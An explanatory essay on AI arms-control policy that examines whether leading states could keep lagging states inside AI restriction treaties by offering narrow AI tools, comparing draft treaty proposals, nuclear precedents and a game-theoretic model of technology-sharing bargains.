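# Technology-sharing bargains to keep lagging states inside AI restriction treaties

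## Why a treaty might offer technology to states that are behind

An AI restriction treaty is an agreement between states that forbids or caps some AI development, such as very large training runs or general autonomous systems. Researchers have drafted versions of one, but none is in force as of December 2026. Such a treaty would face an old difficulty of arms control, which is that the leading state (the one with the most advanced AI) and lagging states (those behind it that might try to catch up) would give up different things by signing. A lagging state may conclude that signing would leave it worse off. One proposed remedy is a technology-sharing bargain, in which the lagging state forgoes one technology and receives access to others in return.

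In a hypothetical case, Ostra has the best AI in the world and Velden is two years behind. Ostra proposes a tool-only treaty, which bans general autonomous systems for every member but permits narrow tools. If both sign, Ostra legally keeps the best systems for drug design, storm forecasting and finding new materials, along with the engineers and computing power to improve them. Velden keeps older versions of the same tools and gives up the one kind of system that might have let it leap ahead. Velden's ministers may sincerely believe that general systems are dangerous, but they will still want to know what their country gets in return for signing.

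### What the treaty would forbid and permit

Many proposed treaties would control computing power, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. They also restrict research that would undermine the cap, for instance by reducing the computation needed to train general systems, and allow international verification of all these measures.

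Members may still run existing AI systems that are not catastrophically dangerous, and they may train new ones with small computing budgets or for narrow, safe domains. A narrow AI tool is built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or forecasting storms, and a superhuman narrow tool outperforms the best human experts at its task. If such tools are legal and valuable, the leading state has something to trade, which makes a technology-sharing bargain conceivable.

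The line between the tools and the banned systems is less clear than it sounds. Barnett counts a system as dangerous if it can cause catastrophe directly, if it can substantially help someone develop a system that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Under that definition, a tool that only sped up AI research would be banned, however narrow it was.

No agreement now in force does any of this. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, but only the European Union had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Even in force, it would not cap development, because its purpose is to keep the use of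 AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2026). China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a separate agreement in July to found an organisation, but that is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop a training run.

China and the United States, the two states that matter most, have so far agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit what anyone may build. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions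 should involve humans, Bessent says*).

More than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in September calling for binding government oversight of the most advanced models, and Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. But he also said that "it is too late to call for a halt" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Governments may therefore never negotiate the kind of treaty that a technology-sharing bargain is meant to support.

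### Open exit and covert cheating

Defection, meaning a breach of the treaty, comes in two forms. A state can leave openly, by announcing its withdrawal or by plainly ceasing to comply. Or it can stay a member, accept whatever membership brings, and build the forbidden thing in secret. (A state that never signs has not defected, though it may worry the members just as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists countries outside the agreement and covert programmes inside it as two of the ways the whole thing could fail.)

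Both forms have happened under earlier treaties on dual-use technologies, which can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) collects cases from five such agreements. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while a member of the convention that banned them, and the world learned of it from defectors rather than through the convention. Iran ran a hidden nuclear programme until an opposition group, rather than the treaty's inspectors, exposed it in 2002. International inspectors then went in and found Iran in breach.

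Open exits from arms agreements can be less clear-cut than the term suggests. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. Russia may have meant this, but without inspections the United States had lost its best means of checking.

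How easily a state could cheat on an AI treaty depends on which part of the work it tries to hide. Training a frontier model may require roughly 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, and a facility of that size uses a lot of power and leaves records. However, the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few chips, and nobody knows how to verify that a state has deleted every copy. A state might also buy chips before the ban and hide them, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Secret research is hard to detect through inspections too, although few people can currently advance the frontier, and rivals might notice if a government quietly hired several of them.

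An offer of technology gives a lagging state a fairly direct reason to stay in the treaty, but a much weaker reason not to cheat. Suppliers can cut the state off as soon as it leaves, whereas a state that cheats in secret keeps receiving the technology until someone catches it. How well the offer deters cheating therefore depends on the odds of detection.

### Why a lagging state might refuse or leave

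*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a race between two states or blocs, in which the decision to defect depends on whether breaking the agreement would raise a state's chance of winning by enough to outweigh the added risk of catastrophe. Critics of a ban think it usually would, so that each state defects even though all of them would do better under mutual restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue against this and finds conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. A state in that position needs no offer of technology, so the bargain is aimed at states that think the danger is lower or value the prize more.

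To begin with, a lagging state that joins the treaty gives up its chance of catching up, which may be a good one. Training methods improve every year, and the estimates Barnett cites for the fall in computation needed to reach a given level of capability run from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the slowest rate, in two years Velden could match Ostra's present systems with a ninth of the computation Ostra used. The fastest rate gives a factor of 3,600, and the gap between the two mostly reflects how poorly anyone can measure this. Ostra would have advanced by then, but a follower that can imitate the leader's earlier systems with much less computation has real prospects, which it would lose under the treaty.

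A country's history can make that sacrifice feel larger than a calculation would suggest. Balakrishnan told an audience in New York that China sees AI in light of its failure to industrialise in time, which brought a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and that it "has absolutely no intention of missing it again". This is a Singaporean minister's reading of Chinese motives, so it is only indirect evidence of Beijing's views, but it is a believable description of how a government might weigh a promise to stop at its current level.

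A second grievance is that a treaty that halts everyone today preserves today's ranking, even when its rules are the same for all. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which nations would have surrendered dangerous nuclear work to an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them attributes the rejection to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. Another blames the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. The plan probably failed for more than one reason. Still, the Soviet objection is the one Velden would raise, and better drafting will not remove it, because it concerns when the treaty halts development.

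Velden would also worry about dependence. Having given up general systems, it would have more need of narrow tools, and Ostra or its companies own the best ones. Anthropic, an American AI company, recently held its model Claude Mythos Preview back from public release and gave access to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions. The model may be able to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and UN Today objected that a private company had chosen the recipients with no government mandate or international oversight. Mythos Preview is a general model, so a tool-only treaty might not permit it, but the same worry applies to narrow tools. A state whose hospitals and power grid rely on foreign software gives its supplier leverage. Velden will also remember that Iran got relief from sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme, and that the United States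 withdrew the relief three years after the deal.

The strength of these reasons depends on how far behind a state is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on the capability gap between the leading state and the next. A state ten years behind might sign for the tools alone, since it was never going to take the lead. Signing is a greater sacrifice for a state only six months behind, which has a real chance of taking the lead and whose signature the others most need.

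### Threats, money, guarantees and technology

Other members have several ways to keep Velden in, and they would presumably combine them.

Threats are the obvious way to keep lagging states in a treaty. The 2025 draft agreement starts with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, then moves to diplomacy and economic sanctions against states that stay outside. Barnett adds that extreme cases might require military force, and that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it. Pressure can work, as when sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal. But a threat addresses none of Velden's three complaints, and it gives Velden a motive to hide its work as well as to stop.

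Money is simpler to negotiate than technology, and anyone can count it. But every dollar Velden receives costs Ostra a dollar, and the price could be enormous if Velden's ministers think general AI would transform their economy. Velden could also easily redirect the money, including to a secret laboratory.

A security guarantee, meaning a promise to defend Velden or at least not to attack it, addresses the fear behind much of Velden's concern with rank. Velden most needs this promise from Ostra, the state it fears, but Ostra's promise is also the one it has least reason to trust. An ally could promise to fight Ostra on Velden's behalf, but it would then risk war.

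Unlike cash, technology can be worth far more to the state that receives it than it costs the state that supplies it. Suppose access to Ostra's drug-design tool is worth $2 billion a year to Velden. Ostra has already paid to develop the tool, and serving Velden costs $100 million a year in computing and staff. Giving Velden the same benefit in cash would cost Ostra twenty times as much. These figures are made up, but software is expensive to create and cheap to supply to one more user. Ostra's costs also include any business its own drug companies lose to Velden's because of the tool, and the bargain gets worse for Ostra as those losses grow.

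The offer may meet only some of Velden's complaints. Benefit sharing means giving others gains from AI that leave relative power roughly unchanged, while power sharing means giving them gains that shift it. Better medicines are mostly benefit sharing, so they compensate Velden for part of what it gave up but don't improve its rank. If Ostra runs the tool on its own computers, the arrangement also deepens Velden's dependence. Ostra could address that complaint by handing over the tool outright, along with the expertise to extend it, but it would then have nothing to withdraw if Velden broke its word.

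The technology Ostra shares may also help Velden cheat, which a cash payment could do only indirectly. A tool for designing chips could help Velden make hardware that isn't on any inspector's list, and engineers who learn to adapt a permitted model gain skills they can use on a forbidden one. This risk is greatest with a near rival, which needs the largest inducement and could do the most with whatever it diverted to forbidden work.

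### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for this kind of bargain. It is a two-tier treaty, under which a few states kept their nuclear weapons while the rest renounced them and accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, both promotes peaceful uses and checks for diversion to weapons. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons likewise supports peaceful chemistry, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement might attract members in the same way, by sharing safe applications. However, one work in Hatz's review argues that the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. If so, the offer of peaceful technology mattered less than the treaty's admirers suppose.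 Sharing peaceful technology can also spread weapons expertise, since a reactor programme trains physicists, some of whom may later work on a bomb. Access to superhuman narrow tools might give a lagging state enough reason to stay inside an AI restriction treaty, or it might spread the capability that the treaty exists to contain.

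## What AI treaty proposals would give lagging states

Most proposals for AI restriction treaties would offer lagging states something for joining. They differ on what to offer, and hardly any make it a duty that a lagging state could enforce.

### From a promise of benefits to a supply of chips

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and regulating those above 10^21. Article VII, on benefits, is a single sentence in which each member undertakes to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the gains from safe AI globally. This commitment is much weaker than the restrictions because members need only help look for measures, and the article names no supplier, quantity or date. The article also covers the whole world and not just members, so a state could stay outside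 the treaty and still expect a share.

Vague promises of this kind have a poor record in foreign aid. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded that target in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025).

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) centres on an exchange of shared benefits for regulation. Its name echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The plan has three linked commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general systems) to common safety standards. The states that stand to gain most from AI would have to pay into programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South. Members would also coordinate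 export controls and security so that outsiders could not undercut the other two commitments. The benefits would compensate states for the burden of regulation, while the controls would stop a state from refusing regulation and buying the same chips anyway. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

Recipients could choose from benefits that include subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead the design of these benefits, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. O'Keefe also warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state defect and keep the chips and model weights it had received.

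*Chips for Peace* would require less of a lagging state than a treaty that allowed only tool AI. Members could keep building frontier systems as long as they met the standards, so the benefits would only have to offset the burden of regulation. The same benefits might seem small to a state that had to give up general AI altogether.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes to reward compliant states mainly with access to the most advanced AI chips. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, including through help with skills and computing infrastructure. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield cites an estimate that these are fewer than one in 400,000 of all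 chips, so most of the chip trade would continue as before. They also suit a conditional bargain because if a state stockpiled them and then broke the agreement, its stock would be out of date within a few years, or even months.

What a state would gain from Belfield's agreement depends on its current access to advanced chips. China already faces American export controls, so the agreement could in principle offer it a way to regain lost supply, though Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import many advanced chips and could lose access under the agreement. Belfield concedes that they might resent it.

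Chips are also what a state most needs for a forbidden training run. Belfield can accept this risk because certified states could train frontier systems under supervision. Under a tool-only treaty, a state could use any large shipment of chips to cheat, so inspectors would have to monitor how it used them.

### What the superintelligence agreement would oblige members to share

The closest thing to a tool-only treaty with full articles is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and obtain approval. Training below 10^22 is unrestricted. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, costing about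 $500,000 in total in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in roughly a week and the upper one in two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, had already used about three times the upper limit.

The draft's technical body may exempt activities that its director considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and may let them exceed the upper threshold under supervision. Under Article VIII, research on specific applications, including drug discovery and materials science, is "permitted and encouraged".

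But these clauses only allow Velden to build narrow tools for itself, and they do not entitle it to any of Ostra's. The United States and China, the founding members of the governing council, can also each veto the exemptions. For any training run between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing. A lagging state that wanted to train a mid-sized protein model would therefore need the consent of the two leading AI powers.

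The explanatory text before the articles suggests attracting members with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but none of the fifteen articles requires either. Under Article VI, the technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, but no member has to sell. Sales of chip-making equipment need the agreement of the whole governing council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Under Article XIII, on testing, members gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. No article commits anyone to defend a member. The firmest concession is financial and fairly small. Council members pay the regular budget, so other states would not have to contribute.

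Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and it sets a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members. The commentary lists members' ability to make and hold chips without "a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive. Such responses could include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes, so for a state that already owns chips, much of the incentive is a promise that it can keep them.

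The draft addresses O'Keefe's worry about states that leave with shared assets. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A state determined to build superintelligence might not cooperate, but its refusal would at least be visible.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) leave a similar gap in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They review three ways to attract signatories: a joint research project, the distribution of AI resources and technology to states behind the frontier, and trade restrictions on states that stay outside. They judge the last two the most promising. However, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty they recommend includes neither benefit sharing nor trade restrictions. It would require audits of models above a computing threshold, and members would have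 to pause development if public safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. The omission may only reflect how early the work is, since researchers can propose a threshold by themselves, but suppliers and recipients would have to negotiate the benefits.

| Proposal | What a lagging state accepts | What it receives | Who supplies it | Duty to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | A cap on training | A share of the gains from safe AI | All members | Only to collaborate in good faith |
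| O'Keefe | Safety regulation and export controls | Model access, computing, training or cash | States that gain most from AI | Yes, but only in outline |
| Belfield | Certified regulation of frontier AI | Advanced chips, help with skills and infrastructure | Chip-producing states and an international agency | Members may export but need not |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Caps on training, monitored chips, limits on research | Permission to keep chips, perhaps security and infrastructure | Other members | None |
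| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits and possible pauses | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | None |

### Offers to a rival and to a small state

The distinction between benefit sharing and power sharing helps explain why a rival and a small state would want different things. If Ostra lets Velden use a medical model that Ostra can monitor and switch off, their relative power hardly changes. If Ostra hands over its best models without monitoring, or gives Velden a vote on what Ostra may build, Velden becomes a stronger rival. The boundary is blurry, since a large enough payment that Ostra could not take back would also shift power by letting Velden buy chips or fund its army.

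Suppose Velden is a great power with a serious AI programme. If it stops, it risks Ostra later breaking its word and pulling far ahead, and benefits that Ostra can withdraw don't reduce that risk. One idea is to offer a rival narrow models that help defence more than attack, such as models that give early warning of missile launches, detect engineered pathogens or secure software. In return, the rival would give up certain high-risk AI development and agree not to steal the leader's model weights. This is a better offer than medicines alone because it makes Velden safer and, at least in principle, leaves Ostra no less safe.

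Purely defensive tools are hard to find between two armed rivals. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences to two sites each, largely because effective defences could weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. An AI system that greatly improved Velden's missile interceptors would raise the same problem for Ostra. A tool that finds flaws in Velden's software might find the same flaws in Ostra's, and Velden's generals may not want to protect their networks with something Ostra built. Pandemic protection is safer to share, since a pathogen threatens both countries. But sharing so few tools is unlikely to persuade a state six months behind the leader to stop.

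Such a state would probably ask for power, and the superintelligence draft would give China a good deal of it. China would have one of the two founding seats on the governing council, a veto over the technical body, and inspectors whose approval other members need for their larger training runs. This power is probably the most valuable thing any of these proposals offers a rival, and it requires no transfer of technology. Other lagging states would get a council seat only if the two founding members agreed.

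A small country with no frontier programme would give up little by signing. Diagnostic tools in its own languages, crop forecasts and some computing time might be enough to secure its membership, and none of them would alter the balance of power. In return, the country would agree not to let foreign companies build data centres there to escape the rules. Belfield compares a state that allows this to a tax haven.

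The offers in these proposals therefore work best on the states least able to break the treaty. They could still be worth making. If the limits on research failed and the computation needed to train a given system kept falling by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years, which Pelos could afford.

### Whether narrow tools could replace a forbidden weapon

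History gives some reason to doubt that major powers would accept the trade. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case in which major powers limited work on a powerful military technology unless they already had another that could do roughly the same job. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is not a clear exception. Although the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of their largest warships, they could keep some battleships and spend the money on cruisers and submarines instead.

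Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent for stopping a technology from spreading. In the arrangement they call NPT+, after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few states keep the technology, agree on norms for its use, and compensate everyone else with economic development. For AI, the compensation might include access to the technology's outputs through an online interface. This precedent supports compensating Pelos for staying out of frontier AI. It is much weaker support for persuading Velden to stop, because it comes from a two-tier treaty rather than a tool-only one.

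Major powers that need a substitute for general AI might find one in shared narrow tools, depending on what they wanted general AI for. Separate tools could analyse satellite images, find software flaws or design new materials. They could not take on a problem that nobody had built a tool for, and the ability to do that is a large part of a general system's attraction. The better a tool replaces the military value of general AI, the less willing Ostra will be to share it. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. A tool like that might be a real substitute for some military purposes, but members would have good reason to keep it to themselves.

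However, the substitute need not match general AI if no other state has it. Under a tool-only treaty, Ostra and Velden both give up general AI, so Velden mainly needs protection from Ostra's permitted tools and from possible cheating. If Velden has nuclear weapons, they may already provide most of that protection, as long as Ostra's narrow tools cannot undermine them, for example by locating Velden's submarines. Shared defensive tools would then only have to supplement that deterrent, whereas a rival without nuclear weapons would need much more from them.

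The historical argument also rests on few cases, because very powerful technologies without a substitute have been rare. Superintelligence may differ from all of them because it could turn on the state that built it. If governments believed this danger was real, they would find it less attractive as a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits on development or an international monopoly is most feasible for AI.

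### Whether sharing would be redundant or coercive

Lagging states may get most of the benefits of AI without a treaty, in which case offering those benefits would give them no added reason to join. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously. Few people need to build their own AI system to benefit from one. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded free language models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in total, and the price of using the leading models has been falling.

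One reply is that access can still be too expensive, or useless without internet and electricity. In early 2025, moderate use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its API cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Falling prices may make access affordable, but they will not help the third of the world's population that lacks a reliable internet connection, so broadband and electricity might do more for Pelos than a better model.

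The treaty would also change what states can get for themselves. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and the superintelligence agreement accepts that nobody can stop people from using those already released. Velden will have these models whether or not it signs, so Ostra cannot use them to bargain. A new narrow tool that Ostra had trained above the cap, under a special exemption, would be much scarcer. The redundancy objection is therefore weaker against offers of tools that the treaty makes hard to build than against offers of ordinary chatbots.

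Scarcity would also make Velden more dependent on Ostra. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests, and note that a supplier with geopolitical motives may see this as an advantage. Ostra might first ask for inspections and later for a trade concession or Velden's vote at the United Nations.

A conditional benefit is not always coercive, since every treaty involves some exchange. A reasonable test of coercion is whether a state that refuses ends up worse off than if nobody had made the proposal. By that test, O'Keefe's subsidised models are an ordinary offer, but the export controls in the same package may not be, because refusing to sell chips to a country that now buys them freely is closer to a threat. Supporters of the controls could reply that an unsupervised cluster endangers everyone else, which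 might justify the pressure.

In Belfield's plan, an international agency would decide whether a state had complied, and a state that had lost access could regain it by meeting published standards. Under the superintelligence agreement, the United States and China could amend the text by consensus between themselves. They would have to consider other members' suggestions but could reject them, so Velden would have little protection if both decided to ask for more.

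A second supplier would give Velden some protection, because competition would limit how much any one supplier could demand. But O'Keefe worries that Chinese offers with fewer conditions could draw states away from the bargain. A second supplier would also let Velden keep its tools after breaking the treaty, unless both suppliers had agreed in advance to cut it off.

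## When trading technology for restraint holds without an enforcer

No court can force Ostra to deliver the tools it has promised or Velden to stop the research it has agreed to give up, so the bargain lasts only as long as both find it worth keeping. That depends on how much the shared tools are worth to Velden, how much they would help it cheat, and whether Ostra has a reason to keep supplying them.

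### What the tools must be worth

Velden's side of the decision comes down to a short sum, here with made-up numbers in arbitrary units. Let s be the amount of technology that Ostra shares and B the benefit Velden gets from membership. If Velden starts a banned programme, p is the chance that it succeeds, W is what success would be worth and c is what the programme costs. More sharing makes membership more valuable, but it may also make a banned programme cheaper and likelier to succeed, so B, p and c all depend on s. Velden has no reason to leave openly if

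B(s) ≥ p(s)W − c(s)

The right-hand side measures the temptation to break the treaty. A state that leaves openly gives up B. A state that cheats in secret keeps B until someone catches it, so what restrains it is q, the chance of detection, and L, the loss it would suffer if caught. Velden has no reason to cheat if

qL(s) ≥ p(s)W − c(s)

Suppose that W is 100 and that Ostra is considering two packages.

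| Package | Benefit B | Chance of success p | Cost c | Temptation pW − c | Velden's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 0.10 | 6 | 4 | Leaves |
| Risky | 8 | 0.15 | 4 | 11 | Leaves |
| Safer | 8 | 0.11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Does not leave |

The risky package might include a chip-design tool and training for the engineers who use it, while the safer one might be mostly medicine. Each adds 8 to the value Velden places on membership. But the risky package also adds 7 to the temptation to leave, so it closes only 1 point of Ostra's 4-point gap. Velden leaves anyway, and its banned programme now has a 15% chance of success instead of 10%. Ostra would have done better to share nothing. The safer package adds only 1.5 to the temptation, so Velden has no reason to leave.

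Velden may still cheat. If the only penalty is losing the tools, its loss if caught, L, is 8. With a 75% chance of detection, Velden expects to lose 6 by cheating, which is more than the temptation of 5.5. With a 50% chance, it expects to lose only 4, so it cheats. The break-even point is about 69%, which is hard to reach when inspectors may be looking for a few dozen researchers and a hidden cluster. Sanctions would help by raising L, and doubling L would halve the detection rate that Ostra needs.

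When the chance of detection is below about 19%, even the safer package backfires. Velden gains more by cheating with the tools than it would have gained with no deal, because the tools make cheating more tempting and Velden will probably never lose them.

W should already account for the danger that the banned system harms its own builder, which the two states may judge differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a case, labelled "Subversion", in which the leading state is frightened enough to pause, but the less worried laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Offering technology would make the most sense with a laggard like this.

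The calculation also assumes that B is guaranteed. Velden will count only on tools that Ostra has a reason to keep supplying, so a fuller account has to include Ostra's choices.

### How the exchange could enforce itself

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain between two states in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others, with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the historical case. It is the most direct analysis of this exchange, but Stafford and Trager marked the draft preliminary and do not seem to have published a later version, so its numbers are best read as illustrations.

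At the start, the leader is G discoveries ahead of the laggard. Each period then runs as follows.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν.
2. Research also causes an accident with probability φ. Each accident costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
3. A discovery that moves the frontier forward has probability θ of being transformative AI, which here just means a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries this will take. When one state gets there, the race is over.
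4. If the race goes on, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Each discovery yields a benefit of α per period, which goes entirely to the state that has it or is split equally if both do. The state that reaches transformative AI first gets τ in every later period, while the other loses κ. Both states discount the future, valuing a payoff one period away at δ times the same payoff now.

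In this model, sharing a discovery only transfers value from the leader to the laggard, since the leader loses α/2 per period and the laggard gains the same amount. Ostra's drug-design tool, by contrast, was worth twenty times as much to Velden as it cost to supply. The gains from the deal in this model therefore come mainly from stopping the laggard's research. The laggard no longer spends resources rediscovering what the leader already knows, both states suffer fewer accidents, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first.

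Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so the laggard keeps learning but stays exactly G behind. When the leader reaches transformative AI, it shares nothing. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard does research, both return to racing permanently. This threat, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is the only enforcement in the model.

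The threat of a race deters the laggard, which would lose the free discoveries, and also the leader, because a laggard only G behind might win. Each delivery keeps the laggard close enough for the leader to remain deterred.

### Why the gap between the two states matters

A large lead can make a race easy to avoid, because a laggard with no hope of winning has little to lose by making a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the "hopeless laggard" effect. It occurs when α, the everyday benefit of each discovery, is low enough. If the gap is also large enough, the laggard stops doing research, either in exchange for technology or because it gives up. If it gives up, the leader need not share anything.

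If α is higher, a laggard will do research however far behind it is, because the discoveries are useful even to a state that will never win the race. The leader then has to decide whether to share technology in exchange for restraint, and it has less reason to do so the further ahead it is, because it is less afraid of losing. This can produce a "Goldilocks" effect, in which the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

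Stafford and Trager give an example in which a period of research yields a discovery with probability 0.4 (ν), and a discovery at the frontier is transformative with probability 0.1 (θ). Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period (α), and a period of research by either state lowers both states' payoffs by 0.25 through expected accidents (λφ). The winner of the race gains 1 per period (τ), the loser loses 4 (κ), and the discount factor δ is 0.95. With these values, transformative AI arrives after 25 periods on average if only the leader does research. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it breaks the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If the gap is two discoveries, both states keep the deal. If it is three or more, the leader breaks it.

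With the same values, a distant laggard gets nothing because the leader gains more by cheating than it loses. By withholding one discovery, the leader gains 0.45 in every later period, worth 9 in total after discounting. If the laggard has no real chance of winning, the race that follows reduces the leader's payoff by a little under 7. Part of that loss comes from the laggard's accidents, and the rest arises because the laggard gains knowledge slightly faster through its own research than it would under the deal. At a gap of two, the risk of losing the race to transformative AI adds just enough to the leader's expected loss to make cheating a mistake.

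If κ falls from 4 to 1, losing the race hurts less. The laggard would then accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would break it at every gap. Lower stakes surprisingly make the deal fail because the leader was sharing only out of fear of losing. With less to fear, it prefers to keep its discoveries and race. In general, the Goldilocks effect appears when discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be decisive, the stakes of the race are high, and α is in a middle range. If α is too high, the deal fails at every gap.

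The gap of exactly two discoveries has no meaning outside the model, and for some other values the bargain holds at several gaps. It is also unclear how a treaty would count discoveries. One suggestion in the draft is that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. But the reasoning behind the result is fairly general. Ostra has the least reason to offer its tools to the distant states that would sign for the tools alone. The main exception is a distant state whose research could cause accidents elsewhere. If those accidents are harmful enough, the leader will make an offer to prevent them, however large its lead.

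*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives some independent support for the lower limit. Its model has no technology sharing, yet racing is still hardest to avoid when the two states are near parity, unless both think that losing control of the technology would be very harmful.

### Why cash can fail where technology works

Ostra could simply pay Velden to stay out of the race. But if it made a single large payment, Velden could take the money and then race. Regular payments avoid that problem but create another, which Stafford and Trager examine in an extension of their model.

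If Ostra pays in cash, it keeps all its discoveries while Velden makes none, so the gap grows. Suppose Velden is two discoveries behind today and would give up racing for good if it fell five behind. Once the gap reaches five, Ostra has no reason to pay. Velden expects this, so it would start racing at a gap of four, while it still had a chance. Ostra expects that in turn, so it would stop paying at four. The same reasoning applies at three and then at two, so neither side agrees to the deal today.

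When the leader shares technology, the gap stays at two, and Velden's threat to race is as strong in the twentieth period as in the first. According to the public summary of *The IAEA Solution*, this is why sharing can succeed even where nobody would believe the leader's promise to keep paying.

In the model, technology beats cash when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. If discoveries are slow, cash payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard even though they will eventually stop. Cash also works in some cases where technology does not. The growing gap between the two states makes cash hard to promise, but it also makes a cash deal safer when it works, because the laggard becomes less and less able to rejoin the race if something unexpected happens.

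Garicano and Rayo study a similar problem in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, where an expert trains a novice who can leave at any time with the knowledge acquired so far. The novice stays only because there is more to learn. Ostra could likewise keep Velden in the bargain by releasing its tools in instalments, as long as it always has better ones to come. The bargain might end if progress in narrow tools stalled, just as an apprenticeship ends when the expert has nothing left to teach.

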